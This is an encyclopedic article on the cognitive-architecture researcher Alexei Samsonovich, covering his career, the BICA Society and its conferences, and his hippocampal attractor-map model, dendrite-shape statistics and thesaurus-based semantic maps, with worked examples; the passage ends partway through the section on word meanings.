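# Alexei Samsonovich: career, research and the BICA Society

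## Career, posts and editorial roles

Alexei Vladimir Samsonovich, born in 1956, is a professor at the National Research Nuclear University MEPhI in Moscow and the founder of the BICA Society, which holds a yearly conference on artificial intelligence modelled on the human mind. He mainly studies cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memory, reasoning and control components meant to produce intelligent behaviour across many tasks.

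A cognitive architecture is a set of general components, such as a short-term memory, a long-term memory and a procedure for choosing the next action. Designers add knowledge for each new task, such as playing chess or booking flights, without changing these components. A biologically inspired cognitive architecture (BICA) has components that imitate those of a brain or a human mind. "BICA" also refers to the society, its conference, a journal and a research programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

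Samsonovich studied in Moscow, earned a doctorate in Arizona with a model of the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory and navigation), spent about fifteen years at George Mason University in Virginia and then took his present post in Moscow. Much of the public information about his career comes from short profiles that he probably wrote himself, though university records and bibliographies confirm some of it.

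### Moscow and Arizona

Samsonovich graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1980, according to his MEPhI staff profile, *Samsonovich Alexei Vladimir*, and his user page on Moscow State University's conference website, *Alexei Vladimir Samsonovich*. He probably wrote both, so the second does little to corroborate the first. The user page lists his level as "Graduate (master)", which was presumably the nearest option on the website's form, since Soviet universities then awarded one long diploma and no master's degree.

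The next eleven years are almost undocumented, and the available sources don't show where he worked in the 1980s or on what. His staff profile credits him with 43 years of work experience and lists publications from 2026, so the count probably starts around 1983. The profile names no employer before 2000. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Alexei V. Samsonovich*, begins in 1992, but dblp would miss most physics papers, so he may have published earlier work.

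Samsonovich's career is better documented from 1991, when he joined the applied mathematics programme at the University of Arizona at about 35. The programme's web page *Alexei Samsonovich* lists his years there as 1991 to 1997. His doctoral advisers were Alwyn Scott, a mathematician who worked on nonlinear waves, and Bruce McNaughton, a neuroscientist who recorded the activity of hippocampal neurons in rats.

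Scott's influence probably came first. A biographical note from a 1992 paper, which appears to describe Samsonovich, places its subject in applied mathematics at Arizona, "studying quantum self-trapping under a National Science Foundation grant". In self-trapping, a vibration in a molecule or crystal distorts its surroundings, and the distortion keeps the vibration from spreading. The note also mentions recent work on the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside a cell. It lists "molecular electronics, quantum computing, and human brain interfacing" as long-term goals but does not mention the hippocampus or cognitive architectures.

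### The 1992 paper on microtubules

This note appeared in *Models for Molecular Computation* (Hameroff and Samsonovich, 1992), a paper in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. Judith Dayhoff, Rafael Lahoz-Beltra and Steen Rasmussen were co-authors. Stuart Hameroff, the first author, was an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona who had been looking for a way the inside of a single cell might process information.

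His candidate was the microtubule, a hollow tube that forms part of the cytoskeleton. Its wall is a regular lattice of the protein tubulin, whose molecules can change shape, or "conformation". The 1992 paper proposed that cytoskeletal proteins could act as "conformational automata", with the shape of each molecule serving as a unit of information.

The idea rests on the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. At every time step, each cell takes a new state according to a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours' states. Very simple rules can make patterns travel across the grid, and some of these systems can carry out any computation. In a microtubule automaton, the cells are tubulin molecules and the states are their shapes. The rule comes from electrical forces between the molecules. Charge is unevenly distributed within each molecule, which makes it a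 small dipole, and neighbouring dipoles push and pull on one another. A change in one molecule's shape can then influence its neighbours at the next step, and a signal can pass along the tube.

Others had started this line of work before Samsonovich joined, and by 1992 it was a decade old. Hameroff (2014), in a memoir of the research, traces it to a 1982 model in which he and a colleague treated microtubules as switching circuits. Cellular automata models followed from 1984, with several physicists as collaborators.

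The paper was theoretical. A simulation can show that a lattice of switching proteins could compute if its molecules followed the assumed rule, but experiments would have to test whether tubulin in a living cell follows it. The assumption about timing is especially demanding, since the cells of a cellular automaton must update in step and a living cell has no obvious clock to synchronize billions of molecules.

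Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed a much more contested theory that consciousness arises from quantum events in microtubules. The automata described here do not rely on that theory, because each molecule is in one definite state at each step. Samsonovich seems to have left the subject soon afterwards, as no later title in his dblp entry mentions microtubules or the cytoskeleton.

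For his doctorate, Samsonovich moved from studying the interior of neurons to studying networks of neurons. In his thesis, *Attractor map theory of the hippocampal representation of space* (1997), he proposed a way for one network in the hippocampus to store maps of many different environments. The university's catalogue lists the thesis and names both advisers, which makes the degree the best-documented event in his early career.

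### George Mason University and the move to MEPhI

Neither of his longer profiles lists a post between his doctorate in 1997 and George Mason University in 2000, which leaves a second gap in the record. dblp has no entries for him between 1992 and 2001, but it covers neuroscience journals poorly, so this is weak evidence of how active he was.

At George Mason he worked at the Krasnow Institute for Advanced Study, a centre for research on the mind and brain. His staff profile lists 2000 as his starting date and his titles as research assistant professor and assistant professor. Underline's *Alexei Samsonovich*, a speaker's biography on a website for conference talks, gives assistant professor as his "highest title" there. At American universities a research assistant professor usually depends on grants and is not in line for a permanent post. None of these sources shows when his title changed.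 His collaborators at George Mason included the neuroscientist Giorgio Ascoli and the computer scientist Kenneth De Jong.

He became a professor at MEPhI in Moscow in 2015. The main source for the date is the university's website, and the first Russian grant on his profile began in July of that year. The Arizona programme still lists George Mason as his "present position", and dblp gave the same outdated affiliation in January 2026.

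### The BICA Society and its conferences

The BICA Society grew out of two autumn symposia on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Samsonovich helped to organise the first, in 2008, and wrote its preface with Shane Mueller. The preface, *Toward a Growing Computational Replica of the Human Mind*, has a title close to the goal that the society later named the BICA Challenge. Samsonovich wrote the preface to the second symposium, in 2009, with Mueller and David Noelle.

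The meeting became independent in 2010. The first BICA conference took place in Washington on November 13 and 14 and was also the first annual meeting of the new BICA Society. A two-page paper in the proceedings introduced the society as a "recently formed nonprofit organization". Its stated purpose was to promote study of these architectures across disciplines and, in particular, to help a "unifying, generally accepted framework" emerge for designing and describing human-level architectures, in a field with dozens of competing designs. Samsonovich contributed a 50-page paper to the same volume, working toward a unified catalogue of the architectures that researchers had built.

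Samsonovich, Kamilla Johannsdottir, Andrea Stocco and Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, signed the introduction. The other three may reasonably be considered co-founders, though writing the announcement together does not prove it. Samsonovich's profiles call him the "founder" and "founding president" and name no co-founders. There is firmer evidence that he led the society later. He signed BICA Society (2018), a diploma for a research award to Antonio Lieto of the University of Turin, as president and as general chair of that year's conference. Its letterhead gives an address in Fairfax, Virginia, the home of George Mason University, so the society kept an American base after its president had moved to Moscow.

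After two years in and around Washington, the conference went to Palermo in 2012, Kiev in 2013 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, then to Lyon, New York, Moscow, Prague and Seattle. The 2020 meeting took place online, with Natal, Brazil, as its host city. The organisers list both Kyoto and Vienna for 2021, followed by Guadalajara in 2022 and Ningbo, China, in 2023. The conference often meets in a city where a collaborator works. Chella works in Palermo, for example, and Tingting Liu of Ningbo University has written several papers with Samsonovich.

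BICA Society's *BICA 2026*, the call for papers for the 17th meeting and the main source for the years since 2023, mistakenly dates the conference in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to 2024. It gives the same year for a conference in Seattle and lists none for 2025. BICA Society's *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, the registration page for 2025, describes that year's conference as the 16th annual meeting and places it at a University of Guadalajara campus in Puerto Vallarta. The 2026 call is the only source for the Seattle conference's 2024 date. It also names two different Springer book series for the proceedings, so the society may have assembled it hastily from earlier versions.

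The 17th meeting was planned for September 9 to 12, 2026, at the Marist University of Merida, Mexico, in person and online, according to its call for papers. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that it took place. The organisers expected a book of papers in November, and its publication would be some evidence that the meeting was held.

This small, informal conference accepts work on any topic in AI, cognitive modelling, brain science and related areas. Authors can submit finished studies, position papers or abstracts, and peer reviewers read all of them. The 2025 page advertises a "friendly, informal atmosphere" and lists a rank of B4, a low grade in Qualis, the Brazilian system for grading publication venues. People without a paper could attend online for free, but authors had to pay a separate registration fee for each accepted paper.

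### Editorial work and awards

Samsonovich has edited or co-edited at least nine volumes of the conference's proceedings. The table follows the list in dblp.

| Meeting | Place | Co-editors | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Washington | Johannsdottir, Chella, Ben Goertzel | IOS Press |
| 2011 | Arlington, Virginia | Johannsdottir | IOS Press |
| 2014 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Paul Robertson | Elsevier |
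| 2016 | New York | Valentin Klimov | Elsevier |
| 2017 | Moscow | Klimov | Elsevier |
| 2018 | Prague | Christian Lebiere | Elsevier |
| 2019 | Seattle | none | Springer |
| 2020 | Online | Klimov | Elsevier |
| 2022 | Guadalajara | Félix Ramos Corchado | Elsevier |

Klimov, Samsonovich's most frequent partner after the move to Moscow, has also written research papers with him. Lebiere is a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the developers of ACT-R, among the best-known cognitive architectures. His presence suggests that the conference had some standing among established researchers in the field. The list may be incomplete, because Samsonovich's staff profile includes a preface and a set of abstracts from the 2023 meeting, and he probably helped with that volume as well.

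According to his MEPhI staff profile, he served on the editorial board of *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures* from January 2012 to July 2019, and in August 2019 took on a series of special issues about BICA and AI in *Cognitive Systems Research*. The profile does not give his rank at either journal. His biography on Underline lists him as editor-in-chief of the "BICA*AI Section" of *Cognitive Systems Research*, which appears to be the same job as the special issues. An editorial he published there in 2021 confirms that he had some such role. The 2026 call still offers the journal as an outlet for selected conference papers.

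These positions affect how his publication record should be read. Of the 73 conference items that dblp lists for him, 36 appeared at BICA conferences, counting prefaces and introductions. He has also published five research papers in *Cognitive Systems Research* since 2020. Founders of small fields commonly publish in outlets they helped to create, and this does not show that the papers are weak. But it makes the number of papers a poor measure of interest in his work outside his own circle. Citations are a somewhat better measure. His staff profile gives an h-index of 25 in Scopus, meaning that 25 of his papers have at least 25 citations each.

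The Underline biography also lists one prize, the James S. Albus Medal for 2019. James Albus was an American engineer who worked on robot control and models of the brain. The biography does not name the organisation that awards the medal, and the staff profile does not mention it. The only evidence for the award is therefore Samsonovich's own account, and readers cannot judge how much recognition it represents without knowing who gave it.

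### Present role

According to his staff profile, the most recent source for his current position, he is a professor in MEPhI's Cybernetics Department and head of the BICA Lab, formally the International Research Laboratory "Cognitive Architectures and Semantic Technologies". He is also scientific advisor to the university's Institute of Intelligent Cybernetic Systems. He teaches courses on biologically inspired cognitive architectures and on cognitive computing, and supervises student research projects. He is still publishing at about 70, and the profile lists seven conference papers dated 2026. Several of these are about virtual tutors and agents that interact socially with people, work he has built around eBICA, his architecture for emotional agents.

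He also remains an organiser of the BICA conference. He is one of four contacts the BICA Society named for the 2026 meeting, along with Ramos and J. Antonio Cervantes in Mexico and Liu in China. One of the two e-mail addresses he gave is at George Mason University. This does not prove that he still works there, since people often keep a university address after they leave, and his own biography refers to his work there as past.

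## The hippocampal model built with Bruce McNaughton

In his doctoral work, Samsonovich studied how a rat's brain tracks the animal's position. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky had reported cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. These are called place cells, and the area where one fires is its place field. A researcher who records enough place cells at once can work out the rat's position from their activity alone.

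Place cells keep firing in the right places in the dark, so they cannot depend on sight alone. Animals also use path integration, which means tracking their position by adding up their own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room by remembering steps and turns. Small errors accumulate, so the animal needs landmarks to correct its estimate from time to time.

In *Deciphering the hippocampal polyglot* (1996), McNaughton, Barnes and colleagues proposed that place cells belong to a preconfigured path-integration network whose map of space takes its scale from the animal's own motion. The idea came from McNaughton's laboratory, and Samsonovich used mathematics and simulation to test whether such a network could work, first in his dissertation and then in a 1997 paper with McNaughton in the *Journal of Neuroscience*.

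The model is built on attractors, which are states that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. In many models of memory, each memory is a separate attractor, like one of many pits in a landscape. Position varies smoothly, so it needs a continuous set of stable states, like the flat floor of a valley. A ball pushed up the side rolls back down, but it can move freely along the floor. A neural network with a continuous family of stable activity patterns is called a continuous attractor network, and its patterns can stand for positions on a line or plane.

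In the abstract of his thesis, Samsonovich identified the main difficulty with this idea. The maps that place cells form in different environments can be statistically independent. Two cells with neighbouring place fields in one room may have distant fields in another. One network must therefore store many unrelated two-dimensional maps, and it was not obvious that these maps could share connections without destroying one another.

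### How the model works

A chart, in the 1997 model, is an arrangement of place cells on an imaginary plane, fixed by their connections, that can serve as the map of an environment. Cells that are neighbours on a chart need not be neighbours in the brain. Each chart is a random reshuffling of the same cells, and the connections of all the charts are simply added together. The strength of the connection between cells i and j is

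Wᵢⱼ = Σₖ exp(−rᵢⱼₖ² / 2σ²)

where rᵢⱼₖ is the distance between the two cells on chart k, and the sum runs over all n charts. The constant σ sets how quickly the connection weakens with distance. It is small compared with the size of a chart, so two cells have a strong connection only if they are close together on at least one chart.

All these connections are excitatory. Inhibition acts on the whole network through a common threshold, which the program sets at every 6-millisecond time step so that only a chosen number of cells fire. Cells close together on a chart excite one another most, so they are the ones that fire. This produces a compact bump of activity on one chart, and the bump's position on that chart represents the rat's position.

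A second layer of cells moves the bump. Each of these cells responds to a combination of place and direction. It receives signals from the place cells, from a system that tracks speed and from head-direction cells, which fire when the animal's head points a certain way. It then excites place cells on the chart that are shifted slightly in its preferred direction. When the rat runs east, the cells tuned to east become active and push the bump east. The faster the rat runs, the more active these cells become and the faster the bump moves.

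A ring of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, can show the mechanism. Suppose three cells can fire at each step. An active cell gives 3 units of excitation to itself, 2 to each neighbour, 1 to each cell two places away and none to the rest. If cells 3, 4 and 5 are firing, cell 4 receives 7 units, cells 3 and 5 receive 6 each, and no other cell receives more than 3. The same three cells fire again, so the bump stays where it is.

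Each active cell in the ring has a partner in the second layer. When the animal moves clockwise, towards the higher numbers, the partner adds 4 units to the next cell along.

| Cell | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the ring | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Push from the second layer | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

Cells 4, 5 and 6 now receive the most input, so they fire next and the bump has moved one step. A push of only 2 units would have failed, because cell 6 would have received 5 units and cell 3 would have received 6. The bump sticks because the ring is so small; in the full model, the push needed to start it moving shrinks towards zero as the number of cells grows.

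The same cells can hold a second chart, which arranges them in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7 and adds the connections that the same rule gives for this order. Cells 3, 4 and 5 are scattered around the new ring, and together they give every cell an extra 2 or 3 units. This nearly even background does not change which three cells lead. But each further chart makes the background more uneven, and too many charts break up the bump. A larger network has more cells in each bump, so it can hold more charts.

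Landmarks influence the bump through a separate set of learned connections. While the bump is at a given place on a chart, the cells that respond to the current view strengthen their connections to the cells in the bump. The same view later moves the bump back to that place. When the rat returns to a familiar room, the view also selects the chart for that room.

The charts exist before this learning. Exploring a new room only links what the animal sees there to places on an existing chart, which would explain why place fields appear almost at once in a new environment. Samsonovich and McNaughton assumed this wiring and did not try to explain how a brain would acquire it.

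### Simulations and predictions

Samsonovich and McNaughton simulated the model in two forms. The detailed form used integrate-and-fire units, which are simplified neurons that add up incoming signals, gradually leak charge and fire when their charge crosses a threshold. Each run started from random activity.

| Units per layer | Charts stored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 45,000 | 6 | A bump formed and moved steadily under constant input |
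| 300,000 | 20 | A bump formed in about 40 milliseconds |
| 30,000 | 100 | A bump formed in 0.8 seconds |
| 30,000 | 200 | No bump formed |

The largest network had roughly as many units as a rat has place cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose cells have many connections with one another. The simulations suggested a capacity of about 0.004 charts per neuron. In a separate mathematical analysis of a simpler network, Samsonovich got 0.0042 and found that the number of charts grows in proportion to the number of neurons. At that ratio, 300,000 neurons could store over a thousand charts. Samsonovich and McNaughton claimed only that the rat could probably store substantially more than 100, because the number of connections per cell is likely to set the real limit. Their largest simulation used about 17,000 connections per cell, many of them negligible, compared with about 12,000 in a rat's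 CA3.

When the simulated rat ran in a circle without sensory input, the network could integrate its path and the bump followed, but it needed a small correction after a few seconds. Weak sensory input corrected an error smoothly by speeding up the bump, while strong input made it jump.

The second, "macroscopic" form ignored individual neurons. It described the network by the bump's position, the perceived heading and which chart was active. Sensory cues, the animal's own motion and random noise moved the bump. This version required little enough computation to simulate whole experiments.

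In one set of experiments, researchers changed the size of a familiar box or track. O'Keefe and Neil Burgess had stretched a box and found that some place fields split in two, and Katalin Gothard and colleagues in McNaughton's laboratory had seen fields vanish on a shortened track. In the model, each end of the enclosure pulls the bump towards that end's original position. As the rat crosses a stretched box, the bump follows one wall and then switches to the other. It switches at a different point on the way back, so a cell in the middle of the chart fires in two places, depending on the direction of travel. In a shortened enclosure, the bump can skip that cell.

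The model also reproduced an odd effect in disoriented rats, whose place fields rotate slowly back into line with a landmark. If sensory cues alone moved the bump, it would lock onto the correct position as soon as it got there. Path integration instead carries the bump past that position in the wrong direction, and the fields return only as the landmark gradually corrects the rat's sense of heading. In a simulation of learning, the map of a newly opened area settled quickly without disturbing the map of the familiar part. Without path integration, the network learned a map in which places on the chart did not match places in the room one to one.

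Experimenters had already published most of these findings, and the macroscopic model had several adjustable settings, including how far each wall's influence reached. The matches therefore show only that the mechanism could produce the effects, not that it does. The same applies to one of the listed predictions, that the bump can jump within one or two cycles of the theta rhythm (a hippocampal oscillation with a period of about 120 milliseconds in the model), because Gothard's group had reported such jumps in 1996.

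Other predictions were easier to disprove. Cells in the second layer should keep the same differences in preferred direction in every environment. Two place cells whose fields do not overlap in the original box should never fire together in a distorted one, as long as the rat stays on the same chart. Samsonovich and McNaughton also proposed a test against O'Keefe and Burgess's rival account, in which sensory input drives place cells directly. If a rat turns its head while standing in one half of a split field, the cell should keep firing under the 1997 model, but under the rival account its firing should depend on the direction of the head.

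### The dispute over read/write memory

The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel and Adam King made the model a central target of their book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). They argued that brains must contain a read/write memory, where a system can store a value and later fetch it for a calculation, as a computer does. A system with such a memory can easily perform path integration by storing two coordinates and updating them after each movement. The 1997 model has no such memory and keeps the position in the continuing activity of thousands of cells. Gallistel and King took it as representative of a large class of models and concluded that the disadvantages of doing without a read/write memory were too great.

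*Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* (Mole, 2014) lists critics' complaints about the model. The first is size, since the array of place cells alone has more than two billion connections, far too many for a desert ant, which is an excellent path integrator with some hundreds of thousands of neurons. But Samsonovich and McNaughton were modelling a rat, whose CA3 has over three billion connections of this kind, with about 12,000 contacts for each of 300,000 cells.

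The complaint about inhibition is stronger, because the program set the common threshold directly at every step, whereas a brain would need signals to travel between cells and arrive in time. Gallistel and King also objected that nobody had shown the network could cope with noise. This is only partly right, because the runs with 45,000 units included random irregularities in the connections, though these stayed fixed throughout a run.

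Their most general argument is that small losses add up when a network holds a number by passing it around a loop. If the number goes around ten times a second and loses 1% each time, only 37% is left after ten seconds. This is a serious problem for a network that stores a quantity as a level of activity. In the 1997 model, the position depends on which cells are firing, and the threshold fixes how many fire, so a small loss of strength does not shrink the stored value. Imperfections make the bump drift instead, which is still a problem because an ant may need to remember its way for tens of minutes.

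Mole, a philosopher, largely accepts the objections to the 1997 model but denies that they apply to neural networks in general. His counterexample is a model of the ant published in 2008 by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues, which has only 5,151 neurons and no map. It divides directions into 36 compass points and gives each a column of 100 memory cells. When the ant moves in a direction, each cell in that direction's column has a 5% chance of switching on, and cells that switch on stay on. The number of active cells records how far the ant has gone that way, and a further stage combines the columns to calculate the direction home. The error is around 20 degrees, similar to that of real ants.

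Real neurons cannot keep firing for a whole journey, so Mole adds loops to hold the pattern for longer. Each cell is either on or off, so a loop can restore its signal to full strength on every pass. His reply refutes the claim that ordinary neural components cannot do path integration, but it does little to defend Samsonovich's model. Mole also thinks Gallistel and King may well be right about more sophisticated kinds of thought.

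### Which parts survived

The biggest change to the 1997 proposal concerns where path integration happens. In 2005, May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Norway discovered grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many places in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells largely keep their spatial relations from one environment to the next, so a single chart could serve for all environments. In their history of the field, Moser, Moser and McNaughton treat the turn to the entorhinal cortex as the start of a new epoch.

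Samsonovich had allowed for something like this. His dissertation also examined a version of the model in which the spatial code originates outside the hippocampus proper, and the 1997 paper briefly raised the possibility of one universal chart in the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas. Many later models divide the work in a similar way. For example, in *Neural Dynamics Indicate Parallel Integration of Environmental and Self-Motion Information* (2019), Laptev and Burgess simulated two linked attractor networks, with place cells driven by the surroundings and grid cells doing path integration.

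Later models of grid cells, which are found in the entorhinal cortex, kept the bump and the layer that pushes it. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, used a similar mechanism in a network of about 16,000 neurons. Without noise, the network's estimate of position was off by less than 15 centimetres after it followed a rat's recorded path for 260 metres and 20 minutes. With realistic variability in firing, such networks stayed accurate for at most about 10 to 100 metres and 1 to 10 minutes, still far longer than the few seconds of the 1997 model. There is also evidence for cells like those in the layer that pushes the bump. Si, Romani and Tsodyks (2014), in *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells*, note that grid cells in the deeper layers of the rat's entorhinal cortex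 also respond to head direction and running speed.

To avoid edges, Samsonovich and McNaughton joined the opposite sides of each chart, which turns the plane into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gallistel and King objected to this as an ad hoc fix. On a torus, a rat running in a straight line would bring the bump back to the same cell repeatedly. Grid cells fire at regular intervals like this, though place cells do not. In 2022 the Norwegian group recorded from hundreds of grid cells at once and found that their joint activity lay on a torus, in both sleeping and waking rats. This is probably the most direct evidence so far for a continuous attractor in the brain's system for tracking position, although it comes from the entorhinal cortex and not from CA3.

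Theoretical work has also supported the idea of many charts in one network. In *Attractor neural networks storing multiple space representations*, Battaglia and Treves (1998) analysed it using statistical physics. They replaced the bell-shaped curve in the connection rule with any function that decreases with distance, and found that the capacity depends mainly on how many connections each cell has and how few cells are active at once. The same two quantities limit networks that store separate memories. Very broad place fields reduced the capacity, which fell to 0.0008 charts per neuron in a fully connected network with fields covering about a quarter of a two-dimensional environment.

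Recordings from CA3 give this part of the theory some support. Karel Jezek and colleagues trained a rat in two boxes that differed only in their lighting, then switched the lights while it was exploring. The activity of its place cells flickered between the two maps. Posani, Cocco and Monasson (2018) reanalysed recordings from this experiment in *Integration and multiplexing of positional and contextual information by the hippocampal network*. They could read the rat's position as accurately during the flickering as in constant light, provided they used whichever map was active at that moment. A network with two charts reproduced this behaviour. This would be expected if a bump jumps between charts and lands in the corresponding place, but the result rests on only 34 cells and 15 switches of the lights.

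Sheintuch, Geva and colleagues (2023) found that place cells in CA3 form correlated groups and have more stable fields than those in CA1, the next stage of the hippocampus. Cells whose activity correlated closely with that of others were also more stable. This pattern fits a network whose cells support one another, though other kinds of network could also produce it.

The ready-made charts in CA3 are the most doubtful part. In 2002 Stringer and colleagues showed how a network could learn the connections it needs, which would make the assumption unnecessary. But *The spatial representations acquired in CA3 by self-organizing recurrent connections* (2013) reports simulations in which learned connections gave a distorted map, too inaccurate for path integration even in a network as large as the real hippocampus. Charts wired in advance did better, but the bump still tended to drift towards certain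 spots, and only an infinitely large network would remove this tendency. St. Clere Smithe and Stringer (2022) consider the evidence for attractors in place cells and head-direction cells substantial, but describe their development as poorly understood.

### From places to memories

At the end of his dissertation, Samsonovich suggested that the brain might use multiple attractor maps to represent things other than space, and that the hippocampus might use them to manage long-term memory. A theory limited to navigation does not explain why people with damage to the hippocampus have trouble with episodic memory, the memory of particular events.

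He returned to the question at George Mason University. In *A simple neural network model of the hippocampus suggesting its pathfinding role*, Samsonovich and Ascoli (2005) proposed that finding a way through a maze and recalling an event are the same operation. Some memories make sense only in light of others. For instance, a person may need to recall a trip, and then a dinner on that trip, before they can recall a remark someone made at the dinner. In the model, one episode connects to another if a person thinking of the first can retrieve and understand the second without the help of any other episode. To retrieve a distant memory, the hippocampus must find a path of connected episodes from the present state of mind to that memory.

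The first simulations model an animal exploring a space. It sometimes pauses, and the CA3 cells that were recently active fire again in a brief burst called a sharp wave. The more recently a cell was active, the more strongly it fires. These cells strengthen their connections to the CA1 cell that represents the current location. Places visited just before arrival therefore become more strongly linked to that location than places visited earlier.

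To return there later, the animal uses these links to choose each move. At each point, the network simulates several small random moves and checks how strongly each one excites the CA1 cell for the goal. The animal makes the move that excites the cell most and repeats the procedure until it arrives. The resulting path is nearly the shortest, although the network never plans the whole route.

When the model is applied to memory, remembered contexts take the place of locations. The search still worked with up to 30,000 abstract contexts and with noise in the network. Samsonovich and Ascoli concluded from this that some memories may be impossible to retrieve without the hippocampus's ability to find paths, and that this ability may have first evolved for navigation. Their evidence was again a simulation, and they included predictions for experimenters to test.

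The 2005 model takes a different approach to the aim of the dissertation's last proposal. Its spatial version leaves out the connections among CA3 cells, which defined the charts and held the bump together in the 1997 model. Learned links from CA3 to CA1 guide the search instead, so the model does not test whether attractor maps can organise memories.

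## Research at George Mason University with Giorgio Ascoli and Kenneth De Jong

At George Mason, Samsonovich's research widened from the shapes of single neurons to the meanings of words and a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole artificial mind. Ascoli, who models the branching of neurons, worked with him on neuron shapes and word meanings. De Jong, known for his work on evolutionary algorithms, joined them on the cognitive architecture. The projects overlapped, and the Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile, *Professor Alexei V. Samsonovich*, lists all of them as current.

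### The shapes of hippocampal cells

A neuron receives most of its signals through dendrites, the branches that grow out of its cell body. In the hippocampus, these branches spread out in a cone shape. Something outside the cell, such as a chemical gradient, might draw them all in one direction, or each dendrite might grow away from its own cell body. Ascoli and Samsonovich compared the two explanations statistically in *Bayesian morphometry of hippocampal cells suggests same-cell somatodendritic repulsion* (2001).

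They used digital tracings of 47 pyramidal cells and 36 granule cells from rats. Each tracing represents a dendrite as a chain of short cylinders. In their model, the next cylinder should point in the direction of the sum

n + a + b·r

where n is an arrow of length 1 in the dendrite's present direction, and r is an arrow of length 1 pointing away from the cell body. The arrow a is the same everywhere in the cell and stands for outside influences. The number b is the strength of the push from the cell body. The actual cylinder then deviates from the expected direction by a random angle, with small angles more likely than large ones.

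If a dendrite is heading north and its cell body lies due west, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, the sum points one unit north and half a unit east. The model therefore predicts a turn of about 27 degrees away from the cell body.

Pyramidal cells have two sets of dendrites, basal and apical, which grow from opposite ends of the cell. For each set, Ascoli and Samsonovich searched for the values of a and b that made the observed turns most likely, which in this model are the values that minimize the average deviation.

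| Dendrites | Push from the cell body (b) | Fixed outside influence (length of a) |
|---|---|---|
| CA3 pyramidal, basal | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| CA3 pyramidal, apical | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| CA1 pyramidal, basal | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| CA1 pyramidal, apical | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Granule | 1.01 | 0.17 |

The push from the cell body was stronger in every class. The high figure for granule cells probably comes from errors in measuring depth, since it fell to 0.36 when the researchers ignored depth. They also redrew some cells by computer, keeping the branching pattern and the first few directions but generating every later turn from the model. Without any push, the dendrites curled into what they called a "cotton ball". With b at 0.5 and a at zero, the redrawn cell looked much like a real one.

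Errors in tracing are a more serious problem, because they make dendrites look more crooked and so raise b. After a correction for an assumed error of half a micrometre, b for the CA3 basal dendrites fell from 0.49 to between 0.14 and 0.25, still well above a. It is also unclear how a dendrite could recognise its own cell body in such densely packed tissue. If all cells released the same repellent, hundreds of them would repel each dendrite at once. Ascoli and Samsonovich suggested that a cell briefly stands out from its neighbours when it fires, and that only its own dendrites are electrically active then. They left it to experimenters to test whether the repulsion is real.

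In later simulations, reported in *Self-referential forces are sufficient to explain different dendritic morphologies* (2013), virtual neurons resembled real ones only when they were grown with forces from the cell itself. This is evidence that repulsion could produce the shapes, but growing neurons may use another mechanism.

### A map of word meanings

Samsonovich and Ascoli also built a map of words, using a different method from the hippocampal model. A semantic map places words or other items in a space so that their positions represent their meanings. Many such maps are based on which words occur in the same documents. This makes opposites hard to represent, since "hot" and "cold" often occur in the same texts.

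In *Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning* (2010), Samsonovich and Ascoli started instead from the synonyms and antonyms in Microsoft Word's English thesaurus. (The journal misprinted Samsonovich's name as "Samsonovic".) They removed contradictory links, words without an antonym and words outside the main connected group, which left 15,783 words with an average of 11 synonyms and 2.7 antonyms each.

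The program gives each word a random position in a space of 26 dimensions, which amounts to an arrow from the centre. It then moves the words to reduce a quantity called the energy, which Samsonovich and Ascoli (2013), in *Augmenting Weak Semantic Cognitive Maps with an "Abstractness" Dimension*, write as

H = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ) + ¼ Σᵢ |xᵢ|⁴

Here xᵢ is the arrow for word i. Wᵢⱼ is +1 for synonyms, −1 for antonyms and 0 for all other pairs. The product xᵢ · xⱼ is positive when two arrows point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. The first sum therefore pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. The second sum grows steeply with the length of the arrows, which keeps their lengths finite.

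In an example thesaurus of three words, "good" and "nice" are synonyms, "good" and "bad" are antonyms, and "nice" and "bad" are not linked. The first three rows below use arrows of length 1.

| Arrangement | "Good" and "nice" | "Good" and "bad" | Length term | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All in the same direction | −1 | +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Nice" beside "good", "bad" opposite | −1 | −1 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
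| The same, with the best lengths | −1.41 | −1.41 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

The last arrangement has the lowest possible energy. The arrow for "good" is longer than the other two (1.30 versus 1.09) because "good" has two links. "Nice" and "bad" end up opposite each other although the thesaurus does not link them, so the map can suggest antonyms that the thesaurus omits.

Three words can fit on one line, but the full thesaurus has thousands of links that pull in different directions, so its words spread over several dimensions. In one run, the angle between "right" and "wrong" grew from 63 to 178 degrees, while the angle between "excited" and "hectic" shrank from 71 to 12. The angle between "right" and "excited" stayed close to 90 degrees.

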